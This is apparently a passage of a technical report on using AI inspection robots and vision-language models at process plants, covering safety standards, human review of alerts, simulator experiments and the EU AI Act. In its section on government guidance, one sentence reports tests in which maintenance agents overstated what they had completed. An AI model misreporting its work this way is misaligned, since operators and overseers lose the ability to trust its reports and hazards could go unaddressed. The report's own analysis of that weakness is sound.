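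TR 5469 also describes letting AI control equipment while a conventional safety function keeps it within safe limits. For example, an AI agent could adjust a pump's speed while a fixed trip stopped the pump if the pressure went too high. Engineers would need to show that the limits are safe whatever the agent does, which is much easier than showing that the agent always chooses well. This is the most promising way to let AI change a process setting without review, but it would still be unusual. In older guidance, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, HSE treats learning systems in direct control of a process as novel and expects an adequate risk assessment.

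TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, companies are to use TS 22440 together with existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says those standards don't comprehensively cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology in safety-critical systems. The project began in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the requirements are final, a company that wants certification has to agree on much of the evidence with its assessor case by case.

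### What government agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

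Their main reason is that LLMs can be unreliable. An LLM can invent a plausible but false answer, and an operator may act on it. The agencies also note that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different answers. By contrast, a technician who tests a gas trip twice with the same test gas can expect the same result. It can also be hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer, which makes errors harder to correct. When software closely links several automatic actions, one mistake can spread through all of them.

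The guidance is voluntary, and the sentence about safety decisions appears in a table of risks rather than among the four main principles. The agencies base that sentence on their own judgement and cite no error rates for it. But the weaknesses they describe do occur. In tests by Patel and colleagues, for example, maintenance agents sometimes overstated what they had completed.

The agencies don't object to automation itself. They direct their guidance mainly at models that learn from data, though they also count some conventional safety instrumented systems as AI that doesn't use machine learning. They urge caution with AI that influences control and recommend keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with that of real faults.

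Defining safety as physical safety doesn't settle which decisions are safety decisions. Ordering an extra inspection of a pump probably isn't one, because a mistake leaves every other safeguard in place. Deciding that a reported leak can wait until Monday probably is, even though it only changes the priority of a work order. A sensible rule would let an AI agent add inspections and raise priorities by itself, but require a person to approve lowering a priority or closing a finding about a hazard.

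No standard lists the actions that a robot's finding may trigger. The table shows how the standards and guidance apply to the six responses that companies might automate.

| Response | Could it happen without review? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Yes | Unreadable views count as missed inspections |
| Alert | Yes | The plant does not depend on the alert to prevent an accident |
| Create a work order | Yes, for an added inspection | Software does not cancel or postpone other safety work |
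| Dispatch a crew | Sometimes | The crew's usual permits and gas checks still apply |
| Change a process setting | Only within narrow limits | A separate conventional system enforces those limits |
| Shut down | Not on current evidence | The whole chain, from camera to valve, meets IEC 61511 |

### When an unnecessary shutdown causes the accident

Letting the robot stop the pump as a precaution can itself be dangerous, for example when a reactor depends on the pump for cooling, so an unnecessary stop is not always safer than a missed leak.

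Safety engineers already treat unwanted trips as a hazard. HSE's *Discipline guidance* for assessing sites' safety reports says companies should show that they have considered whether the operation of a safety instrumented system could start an accident. Many plants also use three sensors and trip only when at least two signal a trip, so one faulty sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a stop.

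The robot's false alarms would matter more than its detection rate here. If it visits the pump three times a day and wrongly reports a leak on 2% of visits, it would cause about 22 unnecessary shutdowns a year, for a pump that leaks badly once in ten years. If one restart in 10,000 leads to a fire, those shutdowns would cause about 0.0022 fires a year. Even a robot that never missed a leak would usually arrive too late, so it would prevent only about 0.000006 fires a year, or about one for every 350 it caused.

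Requiring a second, independent sensor with the same false-alarm rate would reduce unnecessary shutdowns to about 0.44 a year, but those shutdowns would still cause seven times as many fires as the robot prevented. For this pump, the robot's finding should trigger an inspection, and the shutdown should remain with the fixed detector. Switching to a spare pump might be a reasonable compromise if it doesn't interrupt the process, but engineers would have to assess that separately.

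### The robot as an ignition source

A robot's motors, battery or warm surfaces could ignite flammable gas. Plants classify areas by how likely an explosive atmosphere is, and equipment has to suit the area's classification. ANYmal X is built for areas where an explosive atmosphere may occur, but many inspection robots are not.

Adding a gas sensor to an ordinary robot doesn't make it safe around flammable gas. If the sensor takes 20 seconds to respond and the robot walks at half a metre a second, the robot can be ten metres inside the gas before it reacts. Cosmo's robot is to shut itself down when it detects flammable gas. This stops its motors but leaves the battery charged and the robot standing in the gas.

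The protection-layer calculation can include this risk. If an unsuitable robot raises the chance of ignition from 0.1 to 0.2, it doubles the expected number of fires, from 0.0001 to 0.0002 a year. That would outweigh the benefit of finding most of the slow drips. The danger is greatest when software sends the robot to investigate a gas alarm, because the robot is then walking towards a probable leak. The fleet software should therefore block these missions for any robot unsuitable for explosive atmospheres.

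### AI models that change without the plant's approval

Management of change is a plant's formal review before it alters equipment, procedures or software that affect safety. HSE expects it to prevent unauthorised or badly conceived changes. Competent people should design and make the change, and someone has to verify that the safety function still works as required.

Boston Dynamics updates its inspection models in the cloud, so a plant approves the service once, when it enrols, but not each new version. The company also announced that Orbit would start alerting customers to puddles and unauthorised people, and that customers who had already turned on AIVI-Learning would get the feature as soon as it was available. A plant that automatically issues a work order for every alert might find that a new kind of alert has started producing them.

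Whether this fits management of change depends on how the plant uses the findings. If they only add to existing safeguards, the plant could review the service once and record that nothing may depend on it. If the model then got worse, it would waste time or miss some extra faults, but the plant would be no less safe than it was without the robot.

If the robot has replaced the plant's manual rounds, its findings do affect safety. An update could then cause it to miss more leaks without anyone at the plant having reviewed the change, which management of change is meant to prevent. Automatic updates would be clearly unacceptable for a model that trips the pump. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines a system's validation, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Its classification scheme allows learning only during development for every use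 that can affect a safety function, even indirectly.

Cloud updates could fit if the supplier offered:

- a fixed version that stays in use until the customer approves a new one
- notice of each update, with a description of what has changed
- a trial period in which both versions analyse the same pictures
- a way to return to the old version

Boston Dynamics' announcement mentions none of these. The government agencies recommend that companies negotiate related terms, including the supplier's duty to report signs that its AI can give improper advice and the customer's right to switch off AI features.

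Keeping an old model also has drawbacks, since its known errors remain and the supplier may stop supporting it. A plant could reduce the work of approving updates by saving the pictures from its own tests and running every new version on them. If the old version earned a safety credit by finding 29 staged leaks, the new one should have to find them too. Stored pictures would be enough to test a model that judges single images, as long as the camera and route stay the same.

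The plant also has to review physical changes to the site, because repainting a floor, moving a pipe or installing brighter lamps can affect the robot's findings even when the software stays the same. Someone who approves a new floor coating is unlikely to think of the puddle detector, so the review form should include a question about it.

### Protecting findings from tampering

An intruder who could alter findings might hide a real leak or cause unnecessary work orders and shutdowns. The IEC 62443 series, which covers the security of industrial control systems, is based on dividing a plant's equipment into zones with similar security needs and controlling every connection between them. For an inspection robot, this means keeping the fleet software in a separate zone, letting it create work orders but not command controllers, and leaving no route from it to the safety instrumented system.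 Network security can't prevent all tampering, because someone could also place a misleading object or picture in front of the camera. TR 5469 notes that conventional security standards are not sufficient against inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while its software runs normally. The safest protection is to ensure that no single finding, true or false, can endanger the plant.

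## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer sees only the findings sent to her, so she cannot catch a fault the robot misses. Whether she rejects a false finding depends on how much time she has, how often the software is right and what else she can check. The experiments below measure some of these effects, but none tested people reviewing an inspection robot's findings.

### How long does it take to review every alert?

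In the earlier example, a day's inspections produced about 21 alerts, of which about 20 were false. Suppose a plant has ten robots that each produce this many, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each alert. That is enough time to open the picture, compare it with an older one and look up recent readings for the equipment. The work takes

10 × 21 × 3 minutes = 630 minutes = 10.5 hours a day

One person on an eight-hour shift can review 160 of the 210 alerts, leaving 50 unreviewed each day. To review them all, she would have to spend no more than 2 minutes 17 seconds on each and take no breaks. If the control-room operators shared the job around the clock, it would take up 44% of one operator's time.

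Alerts also have to wait. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time s to review, the average wait before the reviewer starts on one is

wait = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of her time that the alerts take up. With alerts spread over 24 hours and someone always available, the wait is just over a minute. If all the patrols take place within 12 hours, ρ doubles to 87.5% and the average wait rises to 10.5 minutes.

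Real alerts tend to come in bunches, which makes the waits much longer. If 40 puddle alerts arrive at once during heavy rain, the reviewer takes almost two hours to reach the last one, which could be for a leaking pump seal.

Reducing false alarms saves more time than reviewing faster. If the software sent an alert only when two independent sensors agreed, the ten robots would produce about 13 alerts a day, which would take 39 minutes to review. But the plant would miss nearly twice as many faults.

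### Reviewing alerts that are mostly false

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask a person to check that the automation is working. The person also gets less practice at the task and so becomes worse at judging it. A planner who walked the inspection rounds for ten years can probably tell an old oil stain from a fresh leak, but a successor who has only seen the robot's pictures may not be able to.

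Bainbridge also cited older research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A reviewer of robot alerts has many to check, but only about one in 22 is real.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 reflections in a row could also dismiss a real puddle.

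The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

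Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms when the software's suggestion was wrong. The percentages won't carry over to industrial plants, because choosing between several grades of mammogram is harder than deciding whether a floor is wet. Reviewers may also trust software that is usually right and ignore software that is usually wrong, and it is unclear which tendency would be stronger in a plant.

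Wrongly dismissing alerts can make review worse than no review. In the earlier cost example, an unnecessary inspection costs $500 and a necessary one prevents a $50,000 loss. The ten robots produce about 200 false alerts and 9.5 real ones a day. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alerts saves about $90,000. If she also rejects a share r of the real ones, the plant loses

9.5 × $50,000 × r = $475,000 × r

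At r = 19%, this loss cancels the saving. If she dismissed 30% of the real faults, as Wolfe's volunteers did with the rarest targets, the plant would do better to send a crew to every alert, provided it had enough technicians.

### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The most relevant experiments on industrial control used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe how 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults. Each fault scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes. The team divided the participants into four groups of 23, with different support:

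- alarms in no order of importance, and procedures on paper
- alarms ranked by importance, and procedures on paper
- ranked alarms, and procedures on a screen
- ranked alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI system that recommended actions

In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup took time to start. The hardest began with a fault in the cooling system that the control room couldn't fix. While many alarms went off at once, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator could repair the fault.

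The AI system used a probability model based on the plant's physical equations to identify the fault and compare possible actions. A second model, trained by trial and error, suggested exact settings. The system showed a setting only if it fell within the range the probability model recommended. When the pressure control failed, for example, the system suggested 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, within a range of 4 to 7.

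#### Faster reactions, lower awareness

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 people with and without the AI. The table shows the average time from the start of the fault to the first corrective action.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
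| Cooling fault with many alarms | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (not a statistically significant difference) |

The team also asked participants questions during each scenario to measure how well they understood what was happening in the plant. The group with AI scored significantly lower overall. The team suggests that people relied on the AI too much, whereas people who worked through the procedures took longer but understood more. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, so people may not notice that they understand less.

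However, the two groups didn't answer the same questions. People without AI had to say which alarm they would check first and why, while people with AI had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared with around the sixth for many others. These differences could explain part of the gap in scores, but probably not all of it, because the AI group also scored lower when asked what would happen after their actions, and the published version of that question was the same for everyone.

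Mietkiewicz and colleagues also write that the AI reduced workload, but the overall workload scores did not differ significantly. Of the six parts of the score, only frustration was clearly lower with AI.

Quicker reactions didn't always lead to a better outcome. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report that the consequences for the plant, averaged over the scenarios, were nearly the same with and without AI.

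#### What if the advice is wrong?

Abbas and colleagues apparently didn't test whether people catch the AI's mistakes. They treated the AI's suggested settings as "ideally optimal" and measured each participant's error as the gap between their setting and the AI's. If the AI had been wrong, someone who sensibly ignored it would have scored badly. The results therefore show the effect of good advice on people, but can't be used to estimate how often they would catch bad advice.

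Some of the AI's advice failed at first. When the nitrogen supply failed, the AI identified the control valve as the cause, then corrected itself about ten seconds later. In the cooling scenario, its first suggestion didn't work because the manual control was also broken, and it then advised participants to call a supervisor. The AI changed its own advice in both cases, so the participants didn't have to find the mistake.

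In Amazu and colleagues' study, participants didn't accept everything the AI suggested. Several didn't notice its suggestions at first, and others skipped important steps. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. When the procedures and the AI seemed to disagree, participants tended to stop using the AI, although the conflict was sometimes only a misunderstanding. A maintenance planner could likewise reject a correct finding because it seems to contradict the equipment's records.

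One participant accidentally shut down the simulated plant while trying to close a window. The "close" and "emergency shutdown" buttons were both blue. A reviewer could make a similar mistake if the buttons for approving and rejecting a finding look alike.

#### Which support helped most when alarms piled up?

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 of the participants to see whether their behaviour could predict success in handling a fault. They used a Bayesian network, which represents how the measurements depend on each other, and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability. The table shows each model's estimated chance of success in the cooling scenario, which had the most alarms.

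| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI | 31% | 45% |

Amazu and colleagues conclude from the Bayesian network that paper procedures with ranked alarms worked best in this scenario, and that the AI did less well than expected. But in the logistic regression, the AI group came first. The best-supported conclusion is that ranking the alarms helped, because that was the only statistically significant improvement in the direct comparison of error rates. Adding AI made no significant difference, but with about 21 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

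The Bayesian network correctly predicted success or failure in 89.5% of cases, but a model that always predicted success would have been right in about 72%, because that share of the attempts in the test data succeeded. The network identified 78% of the failures.

The model also used totals from the whole scenario, such as the number of alarms. A participant who makes mistakes usually sets off more alarms, so the model was partly detecting failures that had already begun. A useful warning system would have to predict failures early enough for someone to step in, which this analysis didn't test.

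Participants' initial reaction time didn't help predict whether they succeeded. A plant that judges reviewers by how fast they clear alerts would therefore measure the wrong thing and encourage them to look less carefully.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

People can do badly when they have too much to check, as happened before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to the EU's Joint Research Centre, a valve had stuck closed without the operators knowing, and the disturbance set off more alarms than they could handle. The flare system, which burns off excess gas, became overloaded. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, a corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

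According to a widely quoted count, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Reviewing them at three minutes each would have taken one person almost 14 hours.

More time might not have been enough, because some of the information was wrong. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system showed the stuck valve as open, and the screens gave no proper overview of the process. A reviewer who looked only at the valve signal would have approved it as normal. She would have needed separate evidence, such as a downstream flow reading, to find the mistake. Someone reviewing a robot's finding likewise needs evidence beyond the image that misled the software.

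The failings HSE lists include attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Leaving the shutdown decision to people under pressure can delay it for too long.

One lesson in IChemE's *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* is to limit alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor. Every robot alert sent to the control room counts towards that number. It would be safer to send routine findings to the maintenance queue and interrupt the operator only for something that needs action within minutes, such as a dangerous gas level.

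### What each kind of review can catch

Plants can arrange review in several ways, and each one leaves different mistakes undetected.

| Design | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | False findings, before anyone acts on them | Missed faults; real faults that the reviewer rejects or reaches too late |
| Veto period | False findings that someone examines in time | Everything that arrives while the reviewer is busy or away |
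| Review above a consequence limit | False findings that would trigger costly or dangerous actions | Serious faults that the software grades as minor |
| Sampled audits with planted test cases | Patterns of error, including missed faults and careless review | Most individual mistakes, which the plant has already acted on |

A reviewer who needs three minutes per alert can examine five alerts in a 15-minute veto period. If rain set off 40 alerts at once, the actions triggered by the other 35 would go ahead without review. If the 210 daily alerts arrived evenly and the only reviewer worked an eight-hour shift, about 140 would arrive while she was off duty.

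A consequence limit saves the reviewer's attention for the findings where it matters most. If one alert in ten exceeds the limit, she has about an hour of work a day instead of 10.5 hours. But the limit shouldn't depend on the severity that the AI model assigns, because a model that misclassifies fuel as rainwater will also grade the finding as minor. The plant could set the limit by the equipment and the action, for example by requiring review of any finding on a hydrocarbon pump that would lead to a process change or a cancelled inspection.

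Amazu and colleagues recommend that people judge a situation themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. For inspection pictures, the reviewer could answer "Is there liquid on the floor?" before seeing the software's answer. This should reduce automation bias, since she can't simply agree with the software. It would also take longer, and the team didn't test it.

#### Planted test cases

An audit can cover pictures that produced no finding, which the other designs leave unchecked, but random sampling finds missed faults slowly. If the ten robots check 10,000 points a day and miss one fault every two days, about one unflagged picture in 20,000 contains a missed fault. An auditor who looks at 100 of these pictures a day would find one about every six and a half months, even if she recognised every missed fault she saw.

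Planting known faults works much faster. A plant can add old pictures of real leaks to the day's images to test the software and the reviewer together. It can also pour water on the floor along the route, which tests the robot as well. To check for automation bias, it can put a known false finding in the reviewer's queue and see whether she approves it. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The plant's software has to stop planted findings before a crew is sent out.

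More test cases give a more precise estimate of how often a reviewer wrongly dismisses faults. If she dismisses 3 of 30 planted faults, her true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%, a range that includes the 19% at which review stopped paying for itself in the cost example. If she dismisses 10 of 100, the range narrows to about 5% to 18%. Planting one fault a day would provide 100 cases in just over three months and add three minutes to her daily work.

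The planted faults might also make the reviewer more alert, because she would see realistic problems more often. But if she learns to recognise the planted pictures, perhaps because they come from an older camera, she could pass every test and still dismiss real leaks.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Approval before action is worthwhile when the unnecessary actions it prevents cost more than the accidents it allows:

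(1 − p) × C × s > p × L × m

As before, p is the probability that the finding is true, C is the cost of an unnecessary action and L is the loss that acting on a real fault prevents. The reviewer rejects a share s of false findings. For a share m of real faults, the plant suffers the loss because she rejected the finding or approved it too late.

The shutdown in the earlier example costs $2 million and could prevent a $20 million loss. If the finding is 69% likely to be true and the reviewer rejects 90% of false findings, requiring approval is worthwhile only if m, the chance that the reviewer rejects a true finding, is below about 4%. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the correct action is one in ten. At that rate, requiring approval would do more harm than good in this example.

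The calculation helps explain why plants don't wait for approval when a fixed gas detector trips a pump. It doesn't justify letting a robot shut down a plant, because it leaves out accidents that an unnecessary shutdown could cause. It also supports letting software add cheap inspections without approval, which leaves the reviewer free to check proposals to postpone an inspection or close a finding. Regulations may still require a person to approve certain actions, and that person may be blamed if one goes wrong, but neither the requirement nor the possibility of blame makes her better at spotting false findings.

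An experiment with working operators gives some evidence for automating the response itself. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021), written by the team that ran the experiment, describes a test of 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant on a realistic simulator. A refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operators had to isolate that part of the plant. They also had to find the one valve that stayed open although the screen showed it as closed.

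Each operator worked with and without software that carried out most of the routine steps, cutting manual actions from about 120 to about 8. They also worked with either about 250 alarms or a filtered set of about five. The automation and the filtered alarms both reduced operators' reported workload, but only the automation significantly reduced gas flaring. The team reports that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35% to 70% overall.

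The automation gave the operators time to look for a fault that the screen did not show, which is a better use of their time than approving 120 routine steps. However, they knew that a valve would fail, so they were probably more suspicious of the display than they would be on an ordinary night shift. The software also followed a sequence that engineers had tested on the simulator and that the plant had used for years. The result supports removing human approval from a well-tested sequence like this one, but it is not evidence that an AI agent could safely choose the steps itself.

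## What do regulators require?

None of the rules below requires a person to approve every finding from an inspection robot. Most of them regulate the plant's hazards and leave the operating company to show that its equipment and procedures are safe. The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight of AI, but they largely don't apply to the leaking pump, because oil refining isn't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure.

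Suppose a vision-language model reports liquid under a pump in an oil refinery. The table compares a system that only creates a work order with one that stops the pump without review.

| Rules | The finding only creates a work order | The finding stops the pump |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed infrastructure | Outside, because oil refining isn't on the list | Outside, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Probably outside | High-risk if it belongs to a product that needs outside assessment |
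| EU Machinery Regulation | Covers how the robot moves | Also covers shutdown software that a supplier sells as a safety component |
| EU and UK major-accident law | Part of the plant's maintenance arrangements | A safety measure that the company has to justify |
| US process-safety rules | Extra monitoring, or part of a required inspection | An emergency shutdown system that the company has to analyse and test |
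| US pipeline valve rule | Doesn't apply inside a refinery | Doesn't apply inside a refinery |

### Two routes to "high-risk" under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. For an inspection robot, the provider is usually the software supplier or the integrator, and the deployer is the operating company.

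The Act covers software that infers its outputs from its inputs, such as a vision-language model, but not a fixed gas detector that trips the pump at a preset limit. The model is still an AI system even if fixed rules turn its finding into a shutdown.

Both routes to high-risk status depend on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition. AI is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

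Sales material counts as evidence of the intended purpose. Boston Dynamics' claim about preventing "critical failures" might therefore matter, depending on whether "critical" refers to safety or to production.

A shutdown system can be a safety component under the EU AI Act even if its supplier sells it as an efficiency tool. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes a new paragraph under which AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count both false alarms and missed faults as failures. If a false alarm could stop a pump that cools a reactor, the system would probably meet this test.

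#### Listed infrastructure

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't name chemical plants.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow this further. The AI counts as high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", meaning that an EU country has formally identified it as one under a separate directive. Gas supply includes the refining and treatment of natural gas, but not oil refining. The draft also does not count hydrogen production as electricity supply.

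This route doesn't cover the refinery pump, even if the AI can stop it, but it could cover the same pump at a natural-gas treatment plant that is a critical entity. A system that stops the pump there would probably be high-risk, because triggering a safe stop in dangerous conditions is a safety function under the draft. The company could cite the fixed gas detector as a backup, but under the draft a backup is relevant without being decisive.

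Work orders are harder to classify. The draft also lists detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could directly lead to harm, which seems to cover a robot looking for leaking seals. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples from the draft, excludes AI that predicts maintenance for gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems still work independently.

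The example closest to this case is a robot that patrols a heating plant on a fixed route. The page also excludes these robots, on the grounds that they can only detect problems and can't take preventive measures or intervene in operations. A system that only creates automatic work orders would probably be excluded too, because a work order doesn't change the process, but the same reasoning would not cover a system that stops the pump.

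The boundary is less clear in other examples. AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdown procedures, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. AI that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges is high-risk even though the bridges can operate without it. A company that relies on the patrol-robot example should therefore have evidence that its plant would stay safe if the robot missed every fault.

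Buying the robot and the shutdown software separately may not keep them from being classed as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines extend to linked AI systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The Act also exempts some AI on the Annex III list, such as AI that only prepares material for an assessment. According to the European Commission, the exemption doesn't cover AI that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. A finding such as "seal leaking, stop pump" contains both. A provider that claims an exemption has to document its reasons and register the system.

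A supplier may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, since companies can keep this confidential. The customer can still require a system that meets the high-risk rules without explaining why.

All of these examples come from drafts published in May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

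#### Products that need outside assessment

The second route covers products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, including those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. AI is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment before sale. AI sold as an add-on or a remote service can also qualify.

The European Commission gives an example very similar to the pump case, in which AI in equipment for explosive atmospheres monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. This AI is a safety component, but it is high-risk only if the equipment also needs outside assessment.

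The outcome can therefore depend on who connects the robot's findings to the plant's controls. A complete gas-monitoring and shutdown product sold by a supplier may count as high-risk, but if the refinery's own engineers link the robot's findings to the pump controller, there may be no new product for an outside body to assess.

A robot built for explosive atmospheres may need outside assessment, but that doesn't automatically make its leak detection high-risk. The definition refers to a safety function for the product, which here is the robot. Stopping the robot's motors in flammable gas would seem to fit because it keeps the robot from igniting the gas, whereas detecting a leaking pump protects the plant.

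### Human oversight and the operating company's duties

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

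The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when a system performs remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A high-risk system could therefore shut down a pump without prior review, provided an operator could supervise it and step in. The "safe state" of a shutdown system needs careful thought, because switching off the AI mustn't leave the pump unprotected.

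Article 26 requires the deployer, here the operating company, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Naming a supervisor who works only during the day would be hard to reconcile with this requirement if the system acts at night.

The company must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk. It must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using high-risk AI at work. If it controls the system's input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. For a robot, that could include choosing waypoints from which the camera can see the pump seal. Article 26 also requires the company to keep logs and report serious incidents.

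Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, an operator of critical gas infrastructure might buy software that only detects leaks and then use it to shut down equipment. The operator would take on a provider's duties, which include risk management and technical documentation and are much heavier than a deployer's.

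Companies have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, even if the AI isn't high-risk. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### When the EU rules take effect

The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

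- **20 January 2027:** the new Machinery Regulation applies.
- **2 December 2027:** the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems on the Annex III list, including safety components of gas and electricity supply.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules apply to AI in products under Annex I. New AI requirements for machinery also have to apply by this date.

Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. The exception is AI intended for public authorities, which has to comply by 2 August 2030.

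When a supplier updates a robot's AI model in the cloud, the robot's exemption depends largely on whether the update counts as a significant change. Fixing a small error probably wouldn't end the exemption, but switching to a model that makes new kinds of decisions might. The plant's own management-of-change review doesn't settle this legal question.

### The robot as a machine

The Omnibus treats machinery differently from most other industrial products. It moved the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the Act's detailed requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

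KAN, a German body that represents occupational-safety interests in standards work, describes this change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late amendment that was long contentious. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers won't have to do a separate assessment under each law.

The change may leave a gap in operating companies' duties. The new machinery rules have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight, accuracy and risk management, but the European Union doesn't require the Commission to carry over Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. A plant whose AI is high-risk only because it is part of a machine therefore wouldn't have those duties under the AI Act, though workplace-safety law would still apply.

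The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator constantly interacting with it. These machines must protect people from collisions by working in a protected area or by detecting nearby people and obstacles.

Where relevant, the machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop or restart the machine, or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see where the machine is working, directly or through cameras, before using these commands. The function must also warn the supervisor of dangerous situations, and the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

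Supervising the robot doesn't amount to reviewing its findings. A supervisor could follow the robot's route perfectly and never look at its picture of a pump. A plant could also comply with the machinery rules and still have nobody available at night to stop an urgent work order during a veto period.

The regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. That term could be read to include or exclude a model whose training ended before sale. Software that stops the robot from hitting a person performs a safety function for the machine, while software that only looks for liquid under a pump normally doesn't.

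### Major-accident law in the EU and UK

The EU's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical accident in 1976, covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. For petroleum products, it applies from 2,500 tonnes, with stricter duties from 25,000 tonnes. A typical refinery exceeds both thresholds.

The directive doesn't mention AI. It requires the company to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. At larger sites, the company also has to submit a safety report explaining how it does this. Its safety management has to cover maintenance, alarms, ageing equipment and corrosion, including how it monitors the condition of its equipment.

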